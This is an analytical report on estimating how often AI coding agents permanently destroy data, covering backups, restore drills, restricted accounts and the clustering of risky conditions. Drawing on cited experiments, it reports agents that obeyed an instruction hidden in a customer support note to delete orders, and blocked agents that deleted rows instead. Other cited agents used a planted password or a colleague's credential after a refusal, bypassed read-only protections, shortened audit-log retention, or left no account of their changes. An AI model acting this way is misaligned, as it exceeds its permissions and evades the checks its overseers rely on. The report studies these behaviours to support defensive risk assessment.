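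An agent's work is easier to replace than a person's. A user can often run the same prompts again, although the result will differ and someone must check it again. A file that a person spent the morning writing may take another morning to redo. The human time needed to recreate lost work is therefore a better measure than the number of lines or files, and it is better to keep separate totals for work by people and by agents. Committing automatically after each agent turn would limit the loss to one turn, as long as the commits included new files.

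### Folders with no repository

People increasingly use agents for office and data work, in folders that may contain contracts, spreadsheets or survey results but no Git repository. Without earlier versions in Git, overwriting a spreadsheet can be as harmful as deleting it. There are also no commits to measure from, so the relevant age is the time since someone last copied the files elsewhere, which depends on the company's backups.

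Checkpoints vary in how well they cover these folders. Copilot CLI's current rewind feature works without a repository. Kiro's command-line version starts checkpoints automatically in a Git repository, but the user must set them up in other folders. Tabnine, another coding assistant, needs Git installed to make checkpoints, and an accountant's laptop may not have it.

Folders outside version control belong in a separate deployment class. A measuring script can easily misclassify them, because `git status` returns an error outside a repository and the script may record that as "no changes". Suppose a company logs 200 destructive commands, 140 in repositories and 60 elsewhere. Half of the commands in repositories and 90 per cent of the others would destroy more than an hour of work that exists nowhere else. The correct share is therefore 124 of 200 commands (70 + 54), or 62 per cent. A script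 that treated the errors as clean folders would report 35 per cent (70 of 200), and one that skipped those folders would report 50 per cent (70 of 140).

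## Whether a usable backup exists

Git holds code, not the contents of a production database, so after a deletion the owner of the database depends on backups. For the harm formula, "no backup" splits into three questions about each copy:

1. Does a copy from before the deletion still exist when someone notices the loss?
2. Does it lie beyond what the agent's credentials can delete?
3. Does it restore into a database that the company can run?

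The conditional modifier is the chance that at least one answer is no:

P(no usable copy) = 1 − P(exists) × P(beyond reach | exists) × P(restores | exists and beyond reach)

Suppose a company has copies of 95 per cent of its databases, 70 per cent of those copies are beyond its agents' reach, and 90 per cent of the copies beyond reach can be restored. Then about 60 per cent of databases (0.95 × 0.7 × 0.9) have a usable copy and 40 per cent do not, so the modifier is 0.40. Moving more copies out of reach would lower it most. Raising that share from 70 to 95 per cent would cut the modifier to 0.19, while perfect restores would cut it only to 0.34 and copying every database only to 0.37.

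A company often has several copies, and at least one of them must pass all three tests. An invented company might have these four:

| Copy | Beyond the agent's reach | Restores | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| A backup table in the production database | No | Yes | 1 day |
| Automatic snapshots in the same cloud account | No | Yes | 6 hours |
| A nightly export to a separate account | Yes | No: the last test failed | 12 hours |
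| A monthly archive in a separate account | Yes | Yes | 20 days |

Three of these copies can be restored and two are beyond the agent's reach, but only the archive meets both conditions. After a deletion, the company could recover most of its records from the archive but would lose those from the last 20 days.

### The age of the copy

Restoring a usable copy still loses everything the company has written since making it, so the loss grows with the copy's age. If the company makes a copy every T hours and losses happen at random times, the newest copy is T/2 hours old on average. If the intervals are uneven, the calculation used for commits applies.

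To turn age into a probability, the company decides how many hours of lost records, h, count as harm. If h is no longer than T, the chance that the newest copy is recent enough is h/T, and the modifier becomes:

P(harm) = 1 − P(usable copy) × h/T

If the company backs up nightly, has a 60 per cent chance of a usable copy and can tolerate losing up to four hours of records, its probability of exceeding that limit is 1 − 0.6 × 4/24, or 0.90. This includes a 40 per cent chance of losing everything and a 50 per cent chance of losing more than four hours of records but not everything. The company should report the two figures separately because the partial loss may be much less serious.

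Many databases can close most of this gap with a change log, a running record of every write. An engineer restores the last full copy and replays the log up to the moment before the deletion. The log has to pass the same three tests as the copy.

Late discovery makes the loss worse. If a company keeps copies for seven days and notices missing rows ten days after they were deleted, every remaining copy was made after the deletion and lacks them. Even if the company had an older copy, restoring the whole database from it would discard ten days of legitimate changes, so someone would have to pick out the missing rows and merge them back in.

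### What database engines can undo

Kaya and colleagues designed their planted-password experiment, published in November 2026, mainly to find out what determines the damage when an agent makes a mistake in a database. They built the same synthetic shop, with production and staging data, on a range of database engines (the programs that store data and carry out commands on it), and marked every fiftieth production record as protected. They counted a loss as permanent if at least one protected record was missing or altered without the task calling for it, and the engine's own recovery features could not restore it.

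The first part of the experiment used no AI. A script made 22 typical mistakes, such as dropping (removing) a table or updating every row, on four relational engines, which keep data in tables. It did so under five permission settings, with and without a backup, in 792 combinations. The backup was the minimum that each vendor's documentation describes. These are the results for the default account:

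| Engine | Applicable mistakes that caused permanent loss without a backup | The same mistakes with a backup |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 17 of 21 | None |
| MySQL | 18 of 21 | None |
| MariaDB | 18 of 21 | None |
| SQLite | 15 of 17 | None |

By default, none of the four database engines can undo a mistake once the change is committed, or made final. They differed only when a table was dropped and the operation was cancelled before committing. PostgreSQL and SQLite restored the table, but MySQL and MariaDB could not because they commit a drop immediately.

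The last column shows that the vendors' instructions work, but it doesn't measure how often real backups do, as Kaya and colleagues point out. The script made each backup just before the mistake, with no legitimate changes in between, and none of the mistakes destroyed it. The experiment therefore assumed favourable answers to the first two questions and a fully up-to-date backup. The restores left one problem on MySQL and MariaDB, where an account with full privileges, created by a mistake, remained because the backup covered the shop's data but not the server's accounts.

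In the second part, six small AI models worked as agents on nine engines, in 9,468 trials. Tasks included freeing disk space, cleaning up staging and fixing a failing report, and the prompts never mentioned the danger. Nobody had prepared a backup, so a lost record could be recovered only through features that the engine has on by default. The next table covers the four main models on the 12 core tasks, and each percentage is based on 431 or 432 trials. "Original rows" excludes trials in which the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders.

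| Engine | Any permanent loss, default account | Any permanent loss, restricted account | Original rows lost, default account | Original rows lost, restricted account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 0% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
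| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| SQLite | 15.5% | Has no accounts | 6.2% | Has no accounts |

Agents were no more careful with Cassandra, destroying protected records in 14.4 per cent of trials with the default account, but Cassandra takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table, and those snapshots restored every lost record. ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for eight minutes. The recovery test succeeded because it ran within seconds, but a person who noticed the loss after ten minutes would have been too late.

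The percentages in the table are shares of all trials, but the harm formula uses the share of losses that were permanent. With the default account, 0 of 62 losses were permanent on Cassandra and 17 of 67 (25 per cent) on ClickHouse. Every loss was permanent on the other seven engines, so a company that relies on their default settings should use a modifier of 1.

In 215 of the 392 trials with permanent loss under the default account, the agent destroyed only `orders_backup`, a copy of the orders stored beside the original. In 154 of these, the agent was following instructions, because the user had left the backup off a list of tables to keep and told the agent to remove everything else. In the other 61, the agent was trying to free disk space, and the backup was easy to remove. The company would still have had its orders but, perhaps without knowing it, would have lost its protection against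 a later mistake.

The scoring also overstates some losses. It counts a deleted order as permanently lost even if the same order survives in `orders_backup`, because the recovery test used only the engine's own features. An engineer could have copied some of those rows back.

### What restricted accounts prevented

The restricted accounts followed the vendors' advice on least privilege, which means giving an account only the permissions its work requires. In the scripted part, they blocked every attempt to drop a table or change its structure. They blocked only a quarter of the mass deletions and none of the mass updates, because an application normally needs permission to delete and change rows.

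The agents' results show the same pattern. On Valkey, nearly all losses of original rows came from commands that empty a whole database, and a restricted account can't run those. With that account, trials with such losses fell from 48 to none. On Kafka they fell from 14 to none, because the restricted account could not delete records or topics (the streams in which Kafka stores messages). On PostgreSQL there were 21 such trials with each kind of account, and on MySQL the number fell from 31 to 29 with the restricted account.

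Most of the remaining losses came from two kinds of case. In the first, Kaya and colleagues had hidden an instruction to delete all cancelled orders in a customer support note, addressed to any automated assistant. On the four SQL engines (PostgreSQL, MySQL, SQLite and ClickHouse), agents that read the note obeyed it 35 to 48 per cent of the time, and the restricted accounts allowed the deletion. In the second, which arose in the disk-space task, some agents were blocked from dropping or emptying a table and deleted its rows instead. This happened in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL.

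On PostgreSQL and MySQL, the restricted accounts mainly protected the backup copy. On PostgreSQL, trials in which the agent destroyed only that copy fell from 38 to 1. But the account could still delete rows, so the copy was safe mostly because agents rarely tried to. An analyst should therefore count such a copy as one the agent can destroy.

The scripted part also tested a denylist, a filter that blocks commands matching dangerous patterns. The stronger of two versions stopped half of the mass deletions and all of the mass updates, more than the restricted accounts did. However, the same people wrote the mistakes and the filter in the same week, so the filter would probably do worse against commands they hadn't thought of. Neither measure stopped a staging clean-up that someone ran on production by mistake, because the account could legitimately use every command in it.

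### Limits of the experiment

All the models were small, and size made little difference within the range tested. Models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters caused permanent loss in 12.0, 10.8 and 12.7 per cent of trials with the default account. This range of sizes is too narrow to predict what a frontier model would do. The results on recovery are easier to generalise, because PostgreSQL can't undo a committed drop no matter which model or person ordered it.

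Some choices in the test setup made particular engines look worse. MySQL keeps a change log by default, but the researchers loaded the data with the log off and cleared it before each trial, so the log could not be used to rebuild anything. A real server with a complete log might recover. On Valkey, production data was in the database where every connection starts, and in 23 of the 57 loss trials an agent that meant to empty staging emptied production instead. The low figure for MongoDB may also be misleading, since the models completed only about a fifth of ordinary tasks on it.

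Kaya and colleagues registered their main hypotheses in advance, but several of the most useful results come from later analyses. They added the recovery test that produced Cassandra's zero after seeing the first results, and they separated original rows from the backup copy even later. Repeated runs of a task usually ended the same way, so the trials provide less information than the same number of independent trials would. Allowing for this widens the 95 per cent interval for MySQL's 15.3 per cent from 12–19 to 7–25 per cent. An even stricter test, which treats each of the dozen task types as one observation, finds no statistically clear benefit from the restricted account for any engine.

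The researchers build LibreDB Studio, an open-source database tool, and sell a related commercial product. They disclosed this and published their code and all the trial records, so others can check the counts. They report no independent human check of the program that scored the trials.

### How many organisations have backups

Official surveys give reasonable figures for whether organisations make copies, but say much less about whether those copies are usable.

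| Organisations | Finding | Questions it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU enterprises, 2024 | 79% back up data to a separate location | Existence, and partly reach |
| UK businesses, late 2025 | 74% back up through a cloud service, 48% by other means | Existence |
| UK charities, late 2025 | 57% through a cloud service, 38% by other means | Existence |
| Large UK businesses, late 2025 | 90% do one or the other | Existence |
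| Australian government bodies, 2024–25 | 67% meet the national standard for backups | All three, in one score |

The EU figure comes from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, as reported in EU Reporter's *93% of EU businesses apply ICT security measures* (2024). Keeping a backup in a separate location protects it against a fire, but not necessarily against an agent that has a password for both locations.

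The UK figures come from the government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which covered random samples of 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities. The two business figures add up to 122 per cent, so at least 22 per cent of businesses use both methods. The survey's list of security controls has no item for keeping backups away from ordinary accounts or testing a restore. The question is whether organisations back up "securely", and respondents decide for themselves what that means. In the smallest firms, the respondent was often the owner or chief executive.

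The Australian figure of 67 per cent is the closest to the quantity the harm formula uses. It is the share of government bodies that reached at least the second of three maturity levels for regular backups, according to *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025), an annual report to parliament by the Australian Signals Directorate, which sets the government's cyber-security standards. Macquarie Government's *Regular backups*, a supplier's summary of the rules, lists a requirement to test restores during disaster recovery exercises. Level 2 also prevents privileged accounts, other than those of backup administrators, from changing or deleting backups, according to The Art of Service's *ACSC Essential Eight*.

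As an estimate of usable copies, 67 per cent is probably too high. The bodies assessed themselves, although 94 per cent of them took part. The exception for backup administrators matters if a developer holds such an account and runs an agent on the same laptop. The rules also leave the quality of a restore test largely to each organisation. ASD's *Regular backups*, a template for documenting compliance, gives no specific guidance on restoring and has a blank for the organisation to describe its own approach. Planning was more common than compliance, with 92 per cent of the bodies covering cyber disruptions in their continuity and recovery plans.

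The Australian figures also depend heavily on how Level 2 is defined. The share of bodies at Level 2 or above fell from 70 per cent in 2022–23 to 59 per cent the next year, then rose to 67 per cent. ASD attributes the fall to its own rule change. Organisations had been backing up whatever they considered "important", but under the new standard they had to consider how critical the data was to their work. Some bodies may therefore have dropped below Level 2 without changing their backups.

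Evidence from actual restores comes mainly from companies that sell backups. Euro Security's *2026 Annual Data Report on SaaS Data Recovery* reports that Keepit, one such vendor, analysed its customers' backup and restore activity and concluded that recovery practice is still immature at many organisations, particularly smaller ones. Keepit has a commercial reason to overstate the problem. But its customers have all paid for backups, so organisations in general may be even less prepared.

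A company can use these surveys to choose a value for a sensitivity analysis, but not to determine whether it could restore its own database. If it hasn't tested its backups, it should use 1 for the modifier, then try 0.33, the share of Australian government bodies below Level 2, to see whether its decision would change.

### The restore drill

A drill answers the first and third questions and measures the age of the copy.

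1. **Choose a database and a backup at random.** The newest backup of the main database is the one most likely to work.
2. **Restore it to a new server that can't reach production.** Use only passwords and encryption keys that would still be available if the production account were gone.
3. **Compare the result with production.** Check the number of rows in each table and the date of the newest record, then start the application and use it.
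4. **Compare the accounts too.** The database experiment shows that a restore can leave an unwanted administrator in place.
5. **Replay the change log, if there is one.** Pick an arbitrary moment, pretend that a deletion happened then, and recover to just before it.
6. **Record the age of the newest record and the time the restore took.** A copy that takes four days to restore may be too slow for a company that can survive only two.

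The comparison script will also help engineers find out what to restore after a real accident, since the agent may not report what it changed. In at least 20 per cent of the trials that caused damage, the agent left no usable account of its changes, mostly because it ran out of turns before reporting.

AWS's *Regular backups* recommends periodic recoveries and points to a way to automate them. Automation helps because a few successful recoveries are weak evidence of a low failure rate. If 10 out of 10 recoveries succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If 30 out of 30 succeed, that upper limit falls to about 10 per cent.

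### Checking whether the agent could delete the copies

The second question needs a separate check, which should only read permissions and never attempt a deletion.

1. **List every copy and where it is.** Include snapshots, exports, change logs and any backup tables inside the database.
2. **Ask what each reachable credential permits.** Run the queries from the agent's own environment, and include any stray credentials that the earlier audit found.
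3. **Look for indirect ways to destroy a copy.** An agent might delete the encryption key, switch off the backup job or shorten the period for which the company keeps copies. In one trial, an agent that was trying to free disk space cut the retention of a production audit log from seven days to four.
4. **Find out what happens to the copies when someone deletes the database.** At DataTalks.Club, the automatic snapshots disappeared with it.
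5. **Check for a deletion lock and for who can remove it.** AWS offers one for its backup vaults. A lock that the agent's own credential can remove doesn't put the copy beyond reach.
6. **Count a copy as within reach if the answer is unclear.**

Suppose a company runs both checks on its 40 databases. It finds copies of 38. Of those, 27 have a copy beyond the agent's reach, and 24 of the 27 can be restored from it. If losses are equally likely across the databases, the modifier is 1 − 24/40, or 0.40. But if half of all losses fall on the 10 databases that developers change most, and only 2 of those have a usable copy, the modifier is 0.5 × 8/10 + 0.5 × 8/30, or 0.53.

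## Why risky conditions must be estimated together

In that last example, the databases that developers changed most also had the fewest usable copies, which raised the modifier from 0.40 to 0.53. Such overlap affects the whole harm formula. If the sessions that skip approval also have production credentials and poor backups, multiplying the averages for each condition can make an estimate more than ten times too low.

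### A company with two kinds of session

Suppose one in ten of a company's agent sessions is run loosely, perhaps by a small team in a hurry, and the rest are run more carefully. Suppose also that the three conditions are independent within each group.

| Class | Share of sessions | Bypass mode | Production credential in reach | No usable copy | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosely run | 10% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.21 |
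| Careful | 90% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.00025 |
| Average | | 0.095 | 0.115 | 0.15 | 0.0212 |

The three averages multiply to 0.0016. The true joint probability comes from multiplying within each class and then weighting the results by the classes' shares of sessions:

0.1 × (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6) + 0.9 × (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1) = 0.0212

That is thirteen times higher, and the loosely run class accounts for 99 per cent of it. If the company's agents attempt 20 deletions a year, spread evenly over sessions, the product of averages gives one permanent loss every 30 years, but the correct rate is one in less than two and a half years.

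Averages can also mislead a company about which fixes work. Banning bypass mode in the careful class would cut the company's overall share of bypass sessions from 9.5 to 5 per cent, but it would reduce the joint probability by only 1 per cent. Bringing the loose class's backups up to the careful class's standard would reduce the joint probability by more than four-fifths.

The example treats every session outside bypass mode as safe. If a classifier handled those sessions and missed 11 per cent of destructive commands, as in Anthropic's test, the true figure would be 0.024 and the product of averages 0.0034, so the error would shrink to a factor of seven. If people handled those sessions and approved 86 per cent of destructive commands, the error would shrink to a factor of about three, because bypass mode would then make little difference in either class.

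### The covariance

For two conditions A and B, the exact rule is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + cov(A, B)

The covariance, cov(A, B), is the share of sessions in which A and B both hold, minus the product of their averages. It is positive if they hold together more often than they would by chance, zero if they are independent, and negative if they hold together less often. At the invented company, the product for bypass mode and a production credential is 1.1 per cent and the covariance is 2.6 per cent, so both hold in 3.7 per cent of sessions.

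With two classes, and independence inside each, the covariance is:

cov(A, B) = w × (1 − w) × (a₁ − a₂) × (b₁ − b₂)

Here w is the share of sessions in one class, a₁ and a₂ are the probabilities of A in the two classes, and b₁ and b₂ are the probabilities of B. With the company's figures, the covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.45 × 0.65, or 0.026. If the classes differ in only one condition, one of the brackets is zero, so the covariance is zero too. Evidence that some developers supervise their agents much less than others therefore doesn't establish clustering unless those developers also tend to have riskier credentials or backups.

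For three conditions, it is easier to use the conditional probabilities in the harm formula:

0.095 × 0.392 × 0.570 = 0.0212

The agent can reach a production credential in 11.5 per cent of all sessions but in 39 per cent of bypass-mode sessions, because more than half of the bypass-mode sessions belong to the loose class. Among bypass-mode sessions with a reachable credential, 94 per cent belong to that class, so the chance that no usable copy exists rises from 15 to 57 per cent.

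Process engineers sometimes refuse to consider several failures at once, calling it "double jeopardy". AIChE says that analyzing simultaneous failures is valid, and even necessary, in a limited number of situations. For AI agents, it seems far-fetched that several risky conditions would occur together only if one assumes they are unrelated.

### What the averages allow

Suppose the company knows only its three averages. In 1,000 sessions, 95 are in bypass mode, 115 have a credential and 150 have no usable copy behind them. All 95 bypass sessions might also meet the other two conditions, or none might meet both. The joint probability could therefore be anything from 0 to 0.095. The general rule for three conditions is:

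max(0, P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − 2) ≤ P(A and B and C) ≤ the smallest of the three

Multiplying the averages gives 0.0016, which is near the bottom of the company's range. The averages provide no reason to choose this value over the true value, 0.0212, or any other value in the range.

Published rates for individual permissions don't show how often those permissions occur together. In the Claude Code settings files that UpGuard (2026) collected, 22.2 per cent allowed any `rm` command and 19.7 per cent allowed any `git push`. An agent with both permissions could delete a local repository and overwrite the copy on GitHub with a forced push. If the permissions were independent, 4.4 per cent of files would contain both, but the true share could be anything from 0 to 19.7 per cent.

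The three permissions needed to publish a change are probably far from independent. `git add` appears in 32.6 per cent of the files, `git commit` in 24.5 per cent and `git push` in 19.7 per cent. If they were independent, all three would appear together in 1.6 per cent of the files. But the commands are consecutive steps in the same job, so a developer who is tired of approving one has probably approved the others too. UpGuard could have counted the overlap in the files, but its article gives only the separate shares.

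### Why the conditions occur together

In a small company, one person may choose the agent's permission mode, decide where to keep the passwords and set up the backups. If that person is short of time, they may do all three badly. These failures are probably less closely linked in a large firm, where a separate team often manages production access and backups whatever permission mode developers prefer.

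In some tools, one setting changes several conditions. By default, Codex runs commands in a sandbox with no network access and a read-only `.git` folder, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The launch option `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, also called `--yolo`, removes both the approvals and the sandbox. The agent can then delete data without anyone checking, send requests to a hosted database, and delete the repository's local history. `--ask-for-approval never` removes the approval prompts but can leave the sandbox in place.

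The choice of tool can have a similar effect. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that one of them, OpenCode, has no operating-system isolation, no risk classifier and no list of dangerous commands. It also found that OpenCode allows most actions inside the project folder by default. However, OpenCode's defaults also make it ask before reading `.env` files, where developers often keep passwords, and reject any action that would need approval when it runs unattended.

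The agent can also link the conditions, because a refusal may prompt it to look for another credential. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real coding sessions and had a language model continue each one by writing the user's messages and the results of the agent's commands. The user asked the agent to publish some code. The agent's own credential failed, but a nearby file contained one belonging to a named colleague. Three frontier models used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of the 100 sessions, with DeepSeek V4 Pro using it most often.

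A judge model could not reliably tell a sample of these continuations from real sessions, so the agents probably weren't just reacting to an obvious test. However, Lim and Neo did not run the same sessions with a working credential, so their result doesn't show how much the refusal contributed. The database experiment by Kaya and colleagues gives more direct evidence on this, since almost every use of the planted password followed a refusal.

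A company that has narrowed its agents' accounts should therefore estimate how often the agents will use stray passwords from the rate after a refusal, not the average rate. How an agent responds to being blocked also depends on the model. In another of Lim and Neo's tests, the agent needed to edit a read-only file. When the project's instructions explicitly prohibited getting around such protection, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing it, but Kimi K3 sometimes still did.

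### Evidence of clustering

*From Delegation to Action Approval* reports a survey in which 203 developers rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how independently their agents worked in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6 per cent of the variance in these ratings (95 per cent confidence interval 22.7 to 32.7), while differences between activities explained only 2.1 per cent (0.4 to 4.8). An agent's freedom therefore seems to depend much more on who is using it than on the kind of work. The remaining 70.3 per cent includes measurement error and the way each person's habits vary from one activity to another.

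Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review. The relationship was statistically clear in 48 of 77 combinations of activity and type of action, with modest correlations of 0.16 to 0.43. Because both habits concern oversight, these correlations are little evidence about credentials or backups.

The survey found no clear relationship between an agent's autonomy and the use of safeguards, such as restricting what the agent can access, in any of 110 combinations of activity and safeguard. Developers who gave their agents more freedom did not appear to compensate with more safeguards, nor did they appear to use fewer, as they would if risky conditions clustered strongly. A survey of this size could easily miss a weak relationship in either direction.

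Oversight also declines as work becomes more complex. On its public API, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87 per cent of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67 per cent for highly complex ones. If complex tasks also needed production access more often, that access and a lack of oversight would tend to occur together. Some complex tasks probably do need it, but one of Anthropic's examples, writing a compiler, doesn't require a production password.

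Anthropic comes closer to a joint measurement in a plot of risk against autonomy. Claude scored each tool call from 1 to 10 on both. Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and plotted each cluster's average scores. It describes the corner where both scores are high as "sparsely populated but not empty". One cluster there, code that hid a way to steal API keys, averaged 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Anthropic suspects that many calls of this type were tests. Deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6 for risk and 4.8 for autonomy.

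Even if few calls score high on both risk and autonomy, the expected harm can be substantial. At the invented company, only 2 per cent of sessions meet all three conditions, yet they account for all of the expected harm. Averaging within clusters can also hide calls that score high on both. Suppose half the calls in a cluster score 1 for risk and 2 for autonomy, and the other half score 5 and 8. The cluster averages 3 for risk and 5 for autonomy. It would have the same averages if half the calls scored 1 for risk and 8 for autonomy and the other half scored 5 and 2, but then no call would be high on both. Anthropic also left out clusters with few calls or few customers, which might include unusual and dangerous deployments.

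Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* looked for clustering in time. It classed a Claude Code turn as having low supervision if a person was active for no more than 30 per cent of it. By that definition, 9 per cent of turns below the 90th percentile in length had low supervision, compared with 83 per cent of the longest 0.1 per cent. Part of the difference follows from the definition, because five minutes of activity is 50 per cent of a ten-minute turn but about 6 per cent of a ninety-minute one.

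The longest turns each produced about 20 times as many commits as the shorter ones, but they are so rare that, at that rate, they would account for only about 2 per cent of all commits. Some long runs were also mostly idle, such as one that spent over three hours waiting for an automated build. These data therefore don't show that a few very long sessions do most of the unsupervised work.

If loosely run sessions do contain more deletions, the error can grow, because each class should be weighted by its share of attempts. Suppose each loose session at the invented company contained nine times as many attempts as a careful one. Loose sessions would then account for half of all attempts, and the joint probability would be 0.105 instead of 0.0212.

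Incidents show that risky conditions can occur together even at a company that studies the problem. Anthropic reports that, in one long-running internal session, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (the units in which a computing cluster runs software) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic's internal incident log also includes an agent that attempted migrations against a production database.

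### Evidence in the other direction

Some precautions would make the conditions less likely to coincide. According to Anthropic's documentation, users should choose bypass mode only in isolated environments, such as containers or virtual machines, where the agent can't cause damage. If everyone at the invented company followed this advice and kept production credentials out of those environments, the joint probability would be zero, and multiplying the averages would overestimate it.

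A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode in June 2026, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of those ran in containers. Its engineers describe sandboxing as "high-maintenance", because anything that needs network access or the host machine breaks the isolation. People working on live systems therefore have the strongest reason to avoid sandboxing.

A container also doesn't protect a database if somebody puts the database's password inside it. OpenAI, which recommends containers for running Codex with full access, warns that a malicious project could steal anything inside the container, including Codex's own credentials.

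Codex also gives different advice depending on whether Git can recover the work. In a folder under version control, it recommends a preset that lets the agent edit files without asking. In other folders, it recommends read-only access. If users accept these recommendations, the agent will have less freedom where its mistakes would be hardest to undo, but OpenAI doesn't report how many users accept them.

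Positive covariance seems more likely than negative, at least for agents on ordinary laptops. Its size is unknown, and the thirteenfold error above was calculated from invented figures. The missing evidence is the joint distribution, or how often each combination of conditions occurs in the same session. Anthropic has counted permission modes, GitGuardian has counted credentials on compromised machines, and governments have surveyed backups. These figures describe different populations, so they can't even provide valid bounds, which require all the averages to come from the same sessions.

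### Peak risk

Conditions can also cluster in time. AIChE's summary defines peak risk as the risk from an activity while it is taking place. It warns that multiplying by the time at risk may be inappropriate for rare, short operations that could have severe consequences.

During a database migration, for example, the agent may need a powerful credential to change the table structure, and the developer may turn off approval prompts so that a long script can finish. The latest backup may also be out of date by the time something goes wrong.

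Suppose a company works 250 days a year and will accept one permanent loss in ten years, or 0.1 a year. On ordinary days, its agents attempt 20 destructive actions a year, each with a 0.0005 chance of causing permanent loss. The annual migration takes one day, with an expected 0.2 attempts. On that day, nothing checks the attempts, the agents can always access the credential, and there is a 0.4 chance that no usable copy exists.

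| Period | Calculation | Expected losses |
|---|---|---|
| 249 ordinary days | 20 × 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| Migration day | 0.2 × 1 × 1 × 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Whole year | | 0.09 |

The company meets its limit, but the migration day carries about 2,000 times the risk of an ordinary day. At that rate, a full year of migrations would cause 20 permanent losses. The time-at-risk calculation multiplies this by 1/250 to get 0.08. The arithmetic is correct, but few managers would approve a day's work if told it had roughly an 8 per cent chance of permanently losing the database.

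The company should therefore assess the migration separately and set a limit for that day. Making a fresh copy that the agent can't reach and testing that it restores might reduce the chance of having no usable copy from 0.4 to 0.05. The expected loss on the migration day would then fall from 0.08 to 0.01, and the annual expected loss from 0.09 to 0.02.

### Measuring the conditions together

The best remedy is to record all three conditions for the same deletion command. A log of modes, a scan of credentials and a backup report can be combined afterwards only if they identify the same sessions and refer to the same database. For example, a session may have a credential for a well-protected customer database while a different database has no backup. That is much less dangerous than having a credential for the one without a backup.

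Starting with the rarest condition saves work. In 1,000 sessions at the invented company, an analyst would find 95 in bypass mode and check only those for credentials. About 37 would have credentials, and the analyst would then test the backups of the databases those credentials can open. About 21 of the 37 would have no usable backup. The analyst would therefore get a joint probability of about 0.021 without inspecting the other 905 sessions. This shortcut works only if the company stops every destructive command outside bypass mode. Otherwise, the analyst should start with all the commands that got past the checks.

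Small samples can miss a rare combination. If the true joint probability were 0.0212, a company that examined 100 independent sessions would have a 12 per cent chance of finding none with all three conditions. If it examined 1,000 and found 21, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 1.4 to 3.2 per cent, or wider if many sessions came from the same few developers.

Codex can supply part of such a record. Its optional telemetry logs the sandbox and approval settings at the start of each conversation and adds a label for development, staging or production. Somebody enters that label by hand, so it doesn't prove which systems the agent could reach. Most teams would also have to start logging or auditing agent actions, since only 20 per cent of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* said they did so.

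### Splitting sessions into classes

If joint measurement isn't practical, the company can divide its sessions into deployment classes and multiply the separate estimates within each class. Process engineers do something similar at plants that make different products in turn, because each run can carry a different risk. For agents, the survey suggests dividing by developer or team before dividing by activity. The tool, its launch settings and whether it runs in a container also matter, and migrations need their own class.

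Splitting helps only if the conditions are roughly independent within each class. Without that assumption, the class averages at the invented company are consistent with any joint probability from 0 to 0.095, the same range as the overall averages.

A small joint sample can test the assumption that the conditions are independent within a class. If they are, bypass mode and a production credential should occur together in 0.5 × 0.7, or 35 per cent, of sessions in the loose class. If the company instead finds 43 per cent, the class may contain two teams of equal size, one with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 for the three conditions and the other with 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3. The class averages would still be 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6, but the probability of all three conditions occurring together would be 0.37, not 0.21. The company should then treat the teams as separate classes.

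### Reporting bounds

A company that has only averages should report the range of results consistent with them. With 20 attempts a year, the range from 0 to 0.095 means between 0 and 1.9 permanent losses a year. If the company could accept 1.9 losses, it can decide without more data. Otherwise, it should measure how often at least one pair of conditions occurs together. Finding that bypass mode and a production credential coincide in 3.7 per cent of sessions would lower the upper limit to 0.75 losses a year, even if nobody had tested a backup.

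## A full estimate for one company

Suppose the invented company that runs some sessions loosely and others carefully has 200,000 agent sessions a year, 20,000 of them in the loose class. It counts each permanent loss of records from a production database as one harm, and will accept one in ten years, or 0.1 a year. It has logged permission modes, scanned for credentials and tested its backups. It has no count of attempted destructive actions, and no data of its own on how many bad commands its reviewers and classifier let through.

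### The inputs

A measured value comes from the company's own records, a borrowed value from somebody else's experiment, and an assumed value from judgement.

| Input | Loose class | Careful class | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions a year | 20,000 | 180,000 | Measured |
| Attempts per 10,000 sessions | 3 | 1 | Assumed |
| Attempts in bypass, manual and auto mode | 50%, 40%, 10% | 5%, 15%, 80% | Measured |
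| Dangerous commands that people approve | 86.4% | 86.4% | Borrowed |
| Dangerous commands that the classifier allows | 11% | 11% | Borrowed |
| Production credential in reach | 0.7 | 0.05 | Measured |
| No usable copy | 0.6 | 0.1 | Measured |

Accident reports would not have provided the attempt rates. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, uses past cyber and software incidents to judge how much an accident costs, but does not treat them as direct evidence of how often agents will cause claims.

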